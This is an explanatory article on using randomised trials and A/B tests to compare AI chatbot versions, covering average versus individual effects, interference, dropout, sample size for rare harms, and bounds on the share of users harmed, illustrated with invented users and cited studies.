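# Comparing AI model versions by randomised trial: what it can show about users on average and about particular users

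## What is being compared, and which comparison nobody can observe

A randomised comparison of AI model versions randomly assigns people to different versions of a chatbot, or to a version with or without some protective measure, and then compares how the groups fare. The outcome may be wellbeing, reliance on the system, false beliefs or harm. Academic researchers run these comparisons as trials with recruited participants, while companies run them on the users of a live product and call them A/B tests. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes such tests on the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Some users see pages from the unmodified system, others see pages from an altered one, and a couple of months of monitoring usually shows which works better. The method is good at estimating a version's average effect on users,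 but it cannot show how a particular participant would have fared with the other version, because each participant gets only one.

Suppose a company runs version A of a chatbot and has built version B, which is warmer and remembers more about its users. Before replacing A, the company wants to know whether B leaves people more dependent. It randomly assigns half of a group of users to A and the rest to B, and four weeks later it asks them all to fill in a questionnaire about dependence.

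A model version is one fixed configuration of an AI system to which a trial can assign a user. The configuration includes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the memory and the safeguards, so two versions can share the same weights and still be different treatments. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. The trial used a "steering vector", an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to turn the model's relationship-seeking behaviour up or down, and gave some participants a model with memory and others one without. Each combination of steering strength and memory is a model version. An arm is one of the groups to which a trial assigns people at random, and in this trial the arms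 also differed in whether people talked about emotional or political topics.

The company also has to decide what it means by "dependent". Existing scales ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants on average disagreed with such statements. Even the dependent participants had a median answer of only 2.5 on a five-point item about always needing chatbots to be available, compared with 1 for the others. A trial that uses such a scale measures an effect on people's scores, which may not be what worries the company.

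An effect also has to be relative to something, as the statistician Paul Holland (1986) insisted in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. That alternative is called the comparator, and it can be another version, no AI at all or a human adviser. Version B may do worse than A but better than some version C that the company never built.

### Six users and twelve scores

Each user has two potential outcomes, whichever version they get: the score they would have after four weeks with A and the score they would have with B. Here are both scores for six invented users, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more dependence.

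| User | Lives alone | Score under A | Score under B | Individual effect (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Ben | no | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Chloe | yes | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Dev | yes | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Elif | no | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Finn | yes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The individual effect is the difference between one person's potential outcomes under the two versions. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects, here −1, so on average B makes people slightly less dependent. (The table gives each user only two scores, as if it made no difference to Ana which version Ben got. Where one person's assignment does change another person's outcome, statisticians speak of interference, and two columns of scores are no longer enough.)

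If Y(A) and Y(B) stand for a user's two scores, then

average effect = mean of [Y(B) − Y(A)] = mean of Y(B) − mean of Y(A) = 4 − 5 = −1.

The middle step is only arithmetic, but the whole method depends on it. It replaces the mean of the differences, which requires both scores from the same person, with the difference of the means, which requires only an average under B and an average under A. Those averages can come from different people.

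When the company runs its trial, it randomly assigns Ana, Chloe and Elif to arm B and the other three to arm A. It can then observe only half of the scores, because each user is in only one arm.

| User | Arm | Score under A | Score under B | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | B | ? | 3 | ? |
| Ben | A | 7 | ? | ? |
| Chloe | B | ? | 7 | ? |
| Dev | A | 5 | ? | ? |
| Elif | B | ? | 3 | ? |
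| Finn | A | 4 | ? | ? |

The users in arm B average 4.33 and those in arm A 5.33, so the estimate is −1, which is exactly right, partly by luck. Six users can be divided into two arms of three in 20 ways, and the resulting estimates range from −1.67 to −0.33. But the mean of all 20 estimates is −1, so the random draw does not bias the estimate, and with thousands of users the spread becomes small, provided the trial meets certain conditions, such as not losing more people from one arm than from the other.

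The last column stays empty. Chloe, for example, has the highest score in arm B. Her local counterfactual is the outcome she would have had, in her situation, under the version she did not get, and nobody ever observes it. In the full table that outcome is 3, so B harmed her. If the gaps in the second table were instead filled so that each user's effect was −1, Chloe would score 8 under A and B would have helped her a little, but the company's records would be exactly the same.

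Recruiting more people does not fill the gaps. Even if each row stood for a million users, the trial would reveal the spread of scores under A (3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, in equal shares) and under B (3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 7), but not which score under A goes with which score under B. If the scores are paired as in the first table, one user in six is more dependent under B, but if they are paired in order from lowest to highest, nobody is. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its exact value. A sound trial identifies the average effect, but with these scores it does not identify the share of users whom B makes more dependent. If the company also recorded who lives alone, it could rule out a share of zero, but anything from one in six to two in six would remain possible.

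This way of thinking comes from farming. In 1923 the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman described a field in which every plot has an unknown "potential yield" for each crop variety, although a farmer can sow only one variety per plot. In the English translation, Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, he pictures one urn per variety, each containing one ball per plot. When a plot's ball is drawn from one urn, the balls for that plot disappear from all the others. His formula for the error of a comparison included the correlation between two varieties' yields on the same plot, which he could not estimate directly and advised setting to 1. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended potential outcomes beyond randomised experiments. In 1986 Holland gave the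 problem of observing only one potential outcome per unit its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Many statisticians call the framework the Rubin Causal Model, but according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), it is called the Neyman Model at Berkeley.

### Four questions

A manager who reads that B lowers dependence by one point may take this as the answer to any of four questions. For the six users, the true answers are these:

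- Does B make users more dependent on average? No. The average effect is −1.
- Does B make some recognisable group more dependent? Yes. The average effect is +1 among the three users who live alone and −3 among the other three.
- How many users does B make more dependent? One in six.
- Did B make Chloe more dependent? Yes, by four points.

A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share characteristics measured before assignment. The timing matters because the version may affect anything measured later, such as hours of use. A trial can estimate a subgroup effect in the same way as the overall average, by comparing the arms within the group. The result may still not match any individual's effect. The average for the three people who live alone is +1, but Chloe's effect is +4, Dev's is −1 and Finn's is 0. The average would equal every user's effect only if a version had the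 same effect on everyone. Holland noted that researchers can partly check this assumption by comparing subgroups. If the subgroup effects differ, the assumption is false. If they agree, it may be true, but the check cannot confirm it. He wrote that where effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the person of interest "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

The fraction harmed is the share of people whose outcome is worse under the new version than it would have been under the old one. It can be large even when the average outcome improves. In an example from Imbens and Rubin's textbook draft *Causality* (2010), having surgery instead of taking a drug changes four patients' survival by +6, −1, +4 and −1 years. Surgery adds two years on average, but two of the four patients die sooner with it. No trial could count those patients, because each patient gets only one of the two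 treatments. For yes-or-no outcomes, Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that trial data determine the fraction harmed only in degenerate cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under one of the versions. Otherwise the data give only bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with them.

The question about Chloe is the one that she, her family or a court would ask. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014), Rubin says that a legal question had always been behind his interest in experiments: "But for this alleged misconduct, what would have happened?" A company running a trial starts with a version and asks what effects it has, whereas a court starts with an injury and asks what caused it. Holland distinguished these as the effects of causes and the causes of effects, and he built his account of statistics on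 the first. The probability of necessity partly connects the two. It is the probability that a person who had a bad outcome under one version would have avoided it under the other. But it also depends on how the two columns of scores pair up, so it can't be calculated from the average effect alone.

### Why conversation widens the gap

Everything so far would also apply to a pill, but a pill's contents are fixed before anyone takes it, whereas a chatbot's user writes half of the conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) adapts potential outcomes to this case. It treats a conversation as a sequence of turns, each made of one message from the AI and one from the respondent. The AI follows a policy, which is a rule that maps the history so far to the next reply. The company assigns the policy, but the conversation is produced only when a person uses the chatbot.

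Suppose Chloe complains about her sister. B sympathises, A asks what happened, and her next message is different in the two cases. The replies to that message also differ, and after a dozen turns the two conversations may not even share a subject. Giving A the twelfth message from Chloe's transcript with B therefore can't show what A would have said at that point, because with A she might never have written that message. Researchers can re-run the model's side while holding the recorded user messages fixed, as in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), but those messages don't respond to the model's new replies.

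Giving Chloe four weeks of A after her month of B would not reliably show how she would have responded to A instead of B. Comparing two tests in sequence works for a light switch, but it relies on two assumptions that Holland spelled out. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when the test takes place, and causal transience means that the first test leaves no trace that would affect the second. Neither is safe for a person over two months. Her job, her health or her relationship with her sister may have changed by then, and she would come to A with a month of habits from B. The second assumption is especially doubtful for dependence, which is itself a lasting effect of use. If B made her dependent, as the company fears, it could no longer test A on her as she was before. Imbens and Rubin accordingly treat the same person at two different times as two different units,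 and call it "a fundamental mistake" to do otherwise. The company can wipe the chatbot's memory between the two months, but this would not undo B's effects on Chloe.

Chance inside the model also matters, because chatbots normally generate text by drawing each next piece at random from a set of likely candidates. Chloe could have typed the same first message to the same version on the same evening and received a different reply, and her month could then have gone differently. Her "score under B" is therefore not really one number. Imbens and Rubin discuss a similar problem with an aspirin supply in which some tablets are weak and others are at full strength, and they solve it by defining the treatment as a randomly selected tablet. Treatment with version B can likewise be defined as a random draw from the conversations that B might produce. This definition suits the company well enough, because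 it will release the version with its randomness rather than a fixed set of conversations. The average effect is then an average over both users and random draws.

It suits Chloe less well. Suppose a month with B has an equal chance of leaving her at 7 or at 3, and so does a month with A. The choice of version then makes no difference to her prospects. Yet if someone could compare her actual month with B, which ended at 7, with a single run with A, they would find a four-point gap half the time and no gap the other half. Even someone who knew everything about both versions and about Chloe could give only a probability that she would have done better with A.

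## What random assignment shows about average effects

The company sees only six of the twelve scores, but its possible estimates average exactly −1, the true average effect, over the 20 possible draws. The average estimate equals the true average effect for any table of scores, and the proof takes a few lines. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the proof in a form that goes back to Neyman and Ronald Fisher, in which every user's two scores are fixed and only the assignment is random.

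Suppose N users take part and the company draws n of them for arm B. Every user has the same chance, n/N, of being drawn. The mean of arm B is the sum of its members' scores divided by n, so over all possible draws

expected mean of arm B = (1/n) × sum over all users of (n/N) × Y(B) = (1/N) × sum of Y(B) = mean of Y(B).

The same steps for arm A give the mean of Y(A). Therefore

expected difference between the arms = mean of Y(B) − mean of Y(A) = average effect.

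Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The derivation doesn't pair a user's score under B with the same user's score under A. Shuffling the A scores among the six users would change the individual effects, but the expected difference would still be −1. The trial can therefore estimate the average effect without showing how any particular user would have scored under the other version.

The matching does affect the margin of error. Neyman's formula, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* presents it, is

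variance of the estimate = S²(A)/(number in A) + S²(B)/(number in B) − S²(effects)/N,

where S² is the variance of the scores or of the individual effects (dividing by one less than the number of users). For the six users this comes to 2/3 + 2.4/3 − 8/6, or about 0.13. The company can estimate the first two terms from its data but not the third, because the third depends on individual effects. The usual practice is to leave it out, which here gives about 1.47. The company will then think its estimate less precise than it is, which is the safer mistake.

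The textbook also uses a simulation to show what goes wrong without random assignment. In a group of 500 simulated patients, a treatment lowers the outcome by about half a point on average. A "perfect doctor", who knows every patient's individual effect, treats only those whom the treatment will not hurt, and the treated patients end up 2.17 points ahead of the untreated. A doctor who assigns treatment by coin toss finds a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect. Users who choose their own chatbot are a little like the perfect doctor's patients, since they may pick the version that suits them. Bottou and colleagues write that a random choice is independent of all potential confounding variables, "known and unknown".

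*On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that random assignment gives every user some chance of getting either version and makes assignment independent of users' potential outcomes. Random assignment does not guarantee that a user in arm B has a single outcome under B regardless of which version other users get. The company has to ensure that itself, along with several other conditions.

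### One version from start to finish

The observed score of a user in arm B has to be that user's score under B. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, says this "seems almost tautological", but the requirement rules out hidden variation in the treatment. Suppose that after two weeks an engineer edits B's system prompt to make the chatbot less flattering. Chloe's final score then reflects two weeks of one chatbot and two weeks of another. If A stays the same, the trial has estimated the effect of a sequence that the company will never release. Memory is less of a problem, because the rule for what B stores about users is part of the version, and the different things it stores about Ana and Chloe are part of the result. But changing that rule halfway through the trial would cause the same problem as editing the prompt.

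Outside researchers often can't tell whether a provider has changed a model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that providers update models silently, and cites substantial shifts in GPT-4's benchmark performance between its March and June 2023 versions. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that the effects in its psychological experiments on GPT-4o weakened in pilot studies. The researchers suspected an unannounced update but couldn't confirm it.

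Model updates distort results most when researchers compare periods instead of arms. If researchers measure users before and after some change, and the provider updates the model in between, they can mistake the update's effect for the effect of the change. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls this "version-drift confounding". Running two arms over the same weeks gives some protection, because an update that reaches both on the same day does not make the comparison unfair, although it does make it harder to say what the researchers have compared.

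In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the researchers deliberately changed the treatment during the trial. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and they gave participants access to it to simulate real-world conditions. Only 11% used it, and the analysis found no significant impact on the results. Adding a model partway through is defensible if the treatment is "access to whatever models are current", but a trial of a particular model version would have needed the treatment to stay the same. For such trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the version, so that every participant in an arm uses the same one throughout.

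### Users who affect one another

Suppose Elif, in arm B, spends her evenings with the chatbot and stops phoning Dev. Dev, in arm A, is lonelier and talks to A more. B has made him more dependent, but his score counts towards A, so B looks better than it is. This is called interference. It undermines the table because, if every user's outcome could depend on everyone's assignment, each of the six would have up to ten scores under A and ten under B, one for each way of assigning the others.

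Interference can also make a small trial a poor guide to a full release. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* gives the example of a vaccine. A trial in a small part of the population measures the effect of vaccination when hardly anyone else is vaccinated. Once most people are vaccinated, even the unvaccinated are fairly safe, so vaccination makes less difference. Similarly, a test that gives B to one user in a hundred measures the effect of B among people whose friends still use A.

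*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) defines the effect of a change as the difference between what would happen if every account got it and what would happen if none did. It covers platforms where people mix with AI-run accounts that can't be identified with certainty. The method starts with each account's estimated probability of being human. It then tracks average outcomes in groups that differ in their share of humans and in how many members got the change, fits an equation to those averages, and uses it to project the humans' average outcomes in both cases. The method recovered the correct effect on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the bots. It is not known whether the equation would describe real users' behaviour.

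A simpler remedy is to randomise whole groups. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two trials of a bot that brings new arguments into a group discussion. People in the same discussion influence each other, so the researchers assigned entire groups, mostly of five, to have the bot or not. Estimates from 200 groups of five are less precise than estimates from 1,000 people who never meet. Group assignment doesn't work for some products. Bottou and colleagues could easily split users of Bing's advertising system into two arms, but every auction involves several advertisers, and they thought it "probably impossible" to control for both users and advertisers at once. Interference is probably slight when users are strangers who each chat with the model in private.

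### People who don't use their version, and people who leave

The main analysis should count everyone in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, including people in arm B who hardly open the chatbot. This approach is known as intention-to-treat. People who give up on B in the first week may be the ones who find its warmth cloying, and they may also be the least likely to become dependent. Dropping them would then leave arm B with the more susceptible users, while arm A still had both kinds. Intention-to-treat estimates the effect of being given B, including the chance of not using it. That is close to what the company wants to know, because some customers will also ignore B after release.

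Estimating the effect on people who engage takes further assumptions. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) sets out two for survey experiments in which some respondents pay no attention. First, the treatment has no average effect on people who would not engage under either assignment. Second, it never makes anyone less engaged. Both are plausible when one group is offered a chatbot and the other is offered nothing. If the offer raises dependence by 0.3 points on average and 60% of people take it up, the average effect among those who do is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5 points. The second assumption seems much less plausible when comparing two chatbots, because some people would use A but be put off by B.

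People who leave before the final questionnaire are a worse problem, because they have no score to count. Suppose B harms Chloe, the most dependent user in its arm, so badly that she can't fill in the questionnaire. Without her score, the mean of arm B falls from 4.33 to 3 and the estimate goes from −1 to −2.33, which makes B look safer. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* points out that analysts who drop incomplete records are selecting on something that happened after assignment, often without noticing.

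Dropout can still bias the comparison when its rate is equal in both arms. One user in ten may leave each arm, out of boredom in A and out of distress in B. An analyst can calculate the estimate for every possible value of the missing score. If Chloe's score could be anything from 0 to 10, the estimate lies between −3.33 and 0. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also advises researchers to watch for dropout that differs between arms, since the difference may itself be a sign of harm.

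### Whether the participants resemble the users

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) distinguishes the average effect on the people in a trial from the average effect in a wider population. The difference in mean outcomes between the trial's groups estimates both if the participants are a random sample of that population, which paid volunteers from an online panel rarely are.

How much this matters depends on how much the effect varies. Take the +1 for users who live alone and the −3 for the others. If p is the share of people who live alone,

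average effect = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3.

If one user in five lives alone, B lowers average dependence by 2.2 points, but if nine in ten do, B raises it by 0.6. Even a perfectly run trial can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong if its participants differ from the users the company wants to learn about. The company can reweight the results if it has recorded the characteristic that changes B's effect, but it may not know which characteristic that is.

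Taking part in a trial can change people. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) discusses "trial engagement effects", which come from being invited or taking part rather than from the assigned treatment. Someone who answers weekly questions about dependence may start to limit their use of the chatbot. If this lowers scores equally in both arms, the difference between the arms stays the same. But if it lowers scores mainly among users of B, because they have more use to cut, the trial will understate B's effect on people who aren't surveyed. An A/B test on a live product largely avoids this problem, at least if it relies on usage records instead of questionnaires.

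### Why adjusting for minutes of use goes wrong

Random assignment makes the two arms comparable on average, and adjusting for how much people use their chatbot discards that comparability. If people in arm B talk to their chatbot for much longer, an analyst may think it fairer to compare heavy users of A with heavy users of B. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, for instance, adjusted for usage.

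In the following invented case, half of the users are lonely and half are not.

| Users | Score under A | Score under B | Use under A | Use under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely half | 6 | 7 | heavy | heavy |
| Other half | 2 | 3 | light | heavy |
| Mean | 4 | 5 | | |

In a hypothetical trial, version B makes every user one point more dependent than version A would, and a plain comparison of the two arms shows this. Adjusting for usage by comparing only heavy users makes B seem to reduce dependence by one point. The heavy users in arm A are all lonely and average 6, while everyone in arm B is a heavy user and the average is 5.

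Random assignment made the two arms alike, but the heavy users of A may still differ from the heavy users of B, because the version affected who became a heavy user. If B creates dependence by keeping people talking, holding talking time constant also removes part of the effect that the company wanted to measure. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* gives the extreme case, in which an analyst who adjusts for the outcome itself always finds an effect of zero. The review *Causal Inference* (2017) credits Cochran in 1957 and Rosenbaum in 1984 with showing that adjusting for variables affected by the treatment generally biases the estimate.

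Minutes of use can serve as a second outcome. A trial can show that B caused dependence to rise by one point and use to rise by forty minutes a day. It is harder to tell how much of the rise in dependence was caused by the extra use.

Adjusting for characteristics measured before assignment is safe and can make the estimate more precise, though the gain may be small. In the same textbook's re-analysis of an American re-employment bonus trial, adjustment reduced the standard error from 0.0359 to 0.0356. Analysts of online experiments also want to use data from the experiment period, because it predicts outcomes better. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) permits this only for variables whose mean is the same in both arms, which would rule out minutes of use here.

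### Subgroups

The proof for the average effect also works within a subgroup of users, because the members assigned to arm B are a random selection from that subgroup. The overall effect is the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by subgroup size, so a version that raises average dependence in every subgroup must raise it overall.

Without randomisation, raw comparisons can show a treatment succeeding more often in every subgroup but less often overall. In a set of kidney stone records described by Bottou and colleagues, open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). This happened because doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment.

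The company has to record the characteristic that defines a subgroup before random assignment. Even "people who live alone" does not qualify as a subgroup if the company asks about living arrangements only at the end of the trial, because version B may have influenced who moved out.

Subgroup results are also much less precise than they look. If a trial is split into two equal groups, each group's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Detecting a difference between groups as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. In the COVID-19 vaccine trial by Pfizer and BioNTech, participants aged 75 and over had no cases in the vaccine arm and five in the placebo arm, which gave an apparent efficacy of 100%. The 95% interval ran from −12% to 100%, so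 that group's results alone were compatible with the vaccine having no effect. The company should also compare subgroup effects directly with each other, because B's effect can be statistically significant among women and not among men without the two effects being different.

Testing many outcomes and subgroups also makes false alarms likely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a hypothetical study that tests 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups, for a total of 48 tests. If the version has no effect on anything and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the study will produce two or three false alarms on average. If the tests are also independent, it has a 91% chance of at least one. Under the guidelines, researchers should name their subgroups in advance, label any others as exploratory, and use a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for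 new causal claims. Even with these precautions, a surprising subgroup result is best treated as a reason for another trial.

### How many people a rare harm requires

Before the trial starts, the company has to decide how many people to recruit. By the usual standard, the trial should have only a 5% chance of finding a significant difference if the versions don't differ, and an 80% chance, called its power, if they differ by the amount that matters.

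A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to clear that line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.8. With n people in each arm, the standard error is the square root of (variance under A + variance under B)/n. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

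n per arm = 7.84 × (variance under A + variance under B) / (difference)².

For average scores on a scale, the numbers are manageable. With the six users' variances of 2 and 2.4, a difference of half a point requires about 138 people per arm. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p). Here is what the formula gives for two harms, each of which B makes a quarter more common:

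| | Rate under A | Rate under B | People per arm | Expected cases, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harm | 10% | 12.5% | about 2,500 | 250 and 313 |
| Rare harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1.25 in 10,000 | about 2.8 million | 282 and 353 |

The gap arises because detecting a rise of a quarter takes roughly 250 to 350 cases in each arm (last column), however rare the harm is, and the trial has to be large enough to produce them. Among rare harms, one that is ten times rarer needs a trial about ten times larger.

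A large effect can be detected with far fewer people. The vaccine trial had about 20,000 people in each arm, with 9 cases of COVID-19 among the vaccinated and 169 among the others. By the same formula, roughly 1,100 people per arm would have been enough to detect that difference. So a trial of ordinary size could detect that a chatbot multiplies a fairly rare harm many times over, but not that it raises it by a quarter.

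Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users of A, and a trial with 1,000 people in each arm finds no difference between A and B. The expected number of cases in arm A is only 0.1, so there were probably no cases to compare. If none of the 1,000 users of B was harmed, the true rate under B could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, which is thirty times the rate under A. Even a trial with 100,000 people per arm would have only about an 8% chance of detecting a 25% increase over A's rate. Yet if 100 million people used B, that increase would mean 2,500 more people harmed.

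"We found no significant increase" offers almost no reassurance about a rare harm unless the company also reports the range of increases that the data rule out. The guidelines suggest equivalence testing for claims that an effect is negligible. The company would state beforehand the largest increase it could accept, and call B no worse only if the data rule out anything larger. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, ruling out a 25% increase would take millions of people.

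## How many users can be worse off when the average improves, and whether that should decide a release

A company can know that B improves the average outcome without knowing how many users B has made worse off. Kallus gives the example of an A/B test in which half of the users shown each version click. The same arithmetic applies to wellbeing. If half of the users given A do well and half of those given B do well, switching from A to B may make no difference to anyone. Or it may harm everyone who would have done well under A and help everyone else, leaving half of all users worse off. The trial results would be the same if the share made worse off were zero, half, or anything in between.

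When an outcome has only two values, there are four kinds of user:

| Kind of user | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | well | well |
| Harmed by B | well | badly |
| Helped by B | badly | well |
| Badly off either way | badly | badly |

A trial can't count the users of each kind, but it does limit the possibilities. Let m0 be the share of users who do well under the old version and m1 the share who do well under the new one. Then

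m0 = share fine either way + share harmed,

m1 = share fine either way + share helped.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

share harmed = share helped + m0 − m1.

The share helped can't be negative, so the share harmed is at least m0 − m1, and at least 0. Everyone whom B harms does well under A, so the share harmed can't exceed m0. They also all do badly under B, so it can't exceed 1 − m1. Therefore

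larger of 0 and m0 − m1 ≤ fraction harmed ≤ smaller of m0 and 1 − m1.

Kallus proved that these bounds are as tight as the data allow, because every value between them is consistent with some way of pairing the outcomes.

The distance between the bounds is the smallest of four shares: users who do well under A, badly under A, well under B and badly under B. The trial identifies the fraction harmed only if one of these shares is zero, that is, if everyone does well or everyone does badly under one of the versions. This is the degenerate case in Kallus's theorem.

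### The isolated users

Suppose one user in five is socially isolated, and the company asked users about this before assigning them versions. Version B is worse for isolated users and better for the rest.

| Users | Do well under A | Do well under B | Fraction harmed, lower bound | Fraction harmed, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated (20%) | 70% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Others (80%) | 95% | 98.75% | 0% | 1.25% |
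| All, ignoring isolation | 90% | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| All, using isolation | 90% | 91% | 2% | 9% |

The average rises by one point, which means 10,000 more people doing well among a million users. But B has harmed between 20,000 and 90,000 people and helped between 30,000 and 100,000.

Knowing who is isolated raised the lower bound from 0 to 2%. The share of isolated users who do well fell by ten points, so B must have harmed at least 10% of them, which is 2% of all users. This loss doesn't show in the overall figures because the other users gained more. In general, the lower bound adds up the average losses of the groups that lose, without subtracting the gains of the groups that gain. Recording another characteristic raises the bound only if that characteristic separates users who lose on average from users who gain.

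The upper bound stayed at 9%, the rate of bad outcomes under B. Within each group, the upper bound is the smaller of the share doing well under A and the share doing badly under B. The share doing badly under B is smaller in both groups (40% against 70%, and 1.25% against 95%), so averaging over the groups gives B's overall rate again. To lower the upper bound, the company would have to find a group in which fewer people do well under A than do badly under B, which means the rates of bad outcomes under the two versions add up to more than 100%. A questionnaire is unlikely to identify such a group when the harm is uncommon. If one user in 10,000 comes to harm under B, the upper bound will almost always be one in 10,000, which the company could have worked out without arm A.

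Characteristics help more when bad outcomes are common. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, re-analysed a trial in which HIV patients received either one drug or a combination of two. They counted patients as doing well if their CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had increased after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the share doing well by 11.9 percentage points. Without patient characteristics, the share of patients worse off with the combination could have been anywhere from 0 to 43.6%. Using them, one analysis narrowed the range to between 0.4% and 31.8%. The 0.4% is not evidence of harm, because the range includes zero once sampling error is taken into account.

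The method uses machine learning to sort patients into at most four groups and then applies the simple bounds to the actual outcomes in each group. If the predictions are poor, the range is wide but still valid. Putting the predictions straight into the formulas is riskier. In one simulation the treatment harmed 19.7% of patients, but this shortcut gave an average range of 3.0% to 12.4%.

The lower bound is especially sensitive to sampling error. In a trial with 2,000 users per arm, about 400 in each arm would be isolated, and the 95% interval for their ten-point loss would run from about 3 to 17 points. The lower bound on the fraction harmed could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.3%. Splitting users into many small groups also inflates the lower bound, because the formula counts every apparent loss and ignores every apparent gain. Suppose the company divides 4,000 users into 20 equal groups,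 and 95% of each group would do well under either version. Chance differences alone would produce a lower bound of about 1.2% on average, when the correct lower bound is zero.

### Outcomes on a scale

Dependence scores have more than two values. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bounds for such outcomes, which come from applying the two-valued argument at every possible cut-off. For example, if a larger share of users score above 5 under B than under A, B must have raised the scores of at least the difference in shares from 5 or below to above 5. The largest such difference over all cut-offs is the lower bound on the share of users who are worse off under B.

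Each of the six users in the first section now stands for a million people. No cut-off has more people scoring above it under B than under A, so the lower bound on the share who are worse off is zero. The upper bound depends on how many users can't be worse off. Five of the six score 4 or less under B, and five score 4 or more under A. At least four must be in both groups, and B hasn't made them more dependent, so at most two in six can be worse off.

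These bounds count a rise of one point the same as a rise of four, but Kallus's version of the theorem also covers the share of people who are worse off by at least a given amount. Among the users who live alone, the scores are 3, 4 and 5 under A and 4, 4 and 7 under B. A user who scores 7 under B has gone up by at least two points, because the highest score under A is 5, and a user who scores 4 under B can have gone up by at most one. No user outside this group is worse off. The trial therefore identifies the share of users who are worse off by two points or more as exactly one in six. The bounds meet here because the invented scores hardly overlap. With real scores they will rarely meet, and Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, expect them to remain uninformative for continuous outcomes even when researchers use baseline characteristics.

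Yan and colleagues also show that the fraction harmed can be zero even when a version has harmful effects, because other effects can offset them. Suppose B's warmth makes people use it for longer. For half of the users, the warmth is harmful but the extra use makes up for it. For the other half, the warmth is good but the extra use undoes the benefit. Nobody is worse off than under A. If the company then limits everyone's use to what it would have been under A, the first half lose the benefit of the extra use but are still harmed by the warmth, so the limited version harms half of all users. A finding that B harms nobody would therefore not carry over to B with a time limit, which is a different model version.

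### What further assumptions buy

To narrow the range, or reduce it to a single number, researchers have to assume something about how each user's outcome with one version relates to their outcome with the other. Trial data can sometimes contradict such an assumption but can't confirm it, because other pairings of outcomes would fit the same data.

The simplest assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the new version harms nobody. The share of users helped is then exactly m1 − m0. The overall figures in the isolated-users example are consistent with monotonicity, and would then imply that B helped 1% of users and harmed none. But the figures for isolated users show that B did harm some users, which the company would not have discovered if it had never asked about isolation. Monotonicity is hard to believe for most changes to a chatbot. Even a safeguard that interrupts long conversations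 may help most people and hurt someone who found the conversation comforting.

Koch and Imai (2026), in *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution*, work out which restrictions on possible outcomes are enough for trial data to determine what share of users has each pair of outcomes under the two versions. A researcher lists the pairs that a user could have, then checks whether the data would determine their shares. With two outcome levels there are four pairs, but a two-arm trial provides only enough information to determine three shares. Monotonicity rules out one pair, so the trial can determine the shares of the remaining three.

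With three levels (say badly, fairly and well) there are nine pairs, and the data can determine at most five shares. Monotonicity leaves six, which is one too many. Suppose B moves one user from badly to fairly and another from fairly to well. The trial results would be the same if B moved one user from badly to well and left the other at fairly, but B helps two users in the first case and only one in the second. If the researcher also assumes that nobody moves by more than one level, five pairs remain and the trial identifies their shares. Some lists of five or fewer pairs still fail, so the full test is whether a particular matrix built from the list can be inverted. Koch and Imai also derive conditions that the data must satisfy if a restriction is true, so the data can refute a restriction but not prove it.

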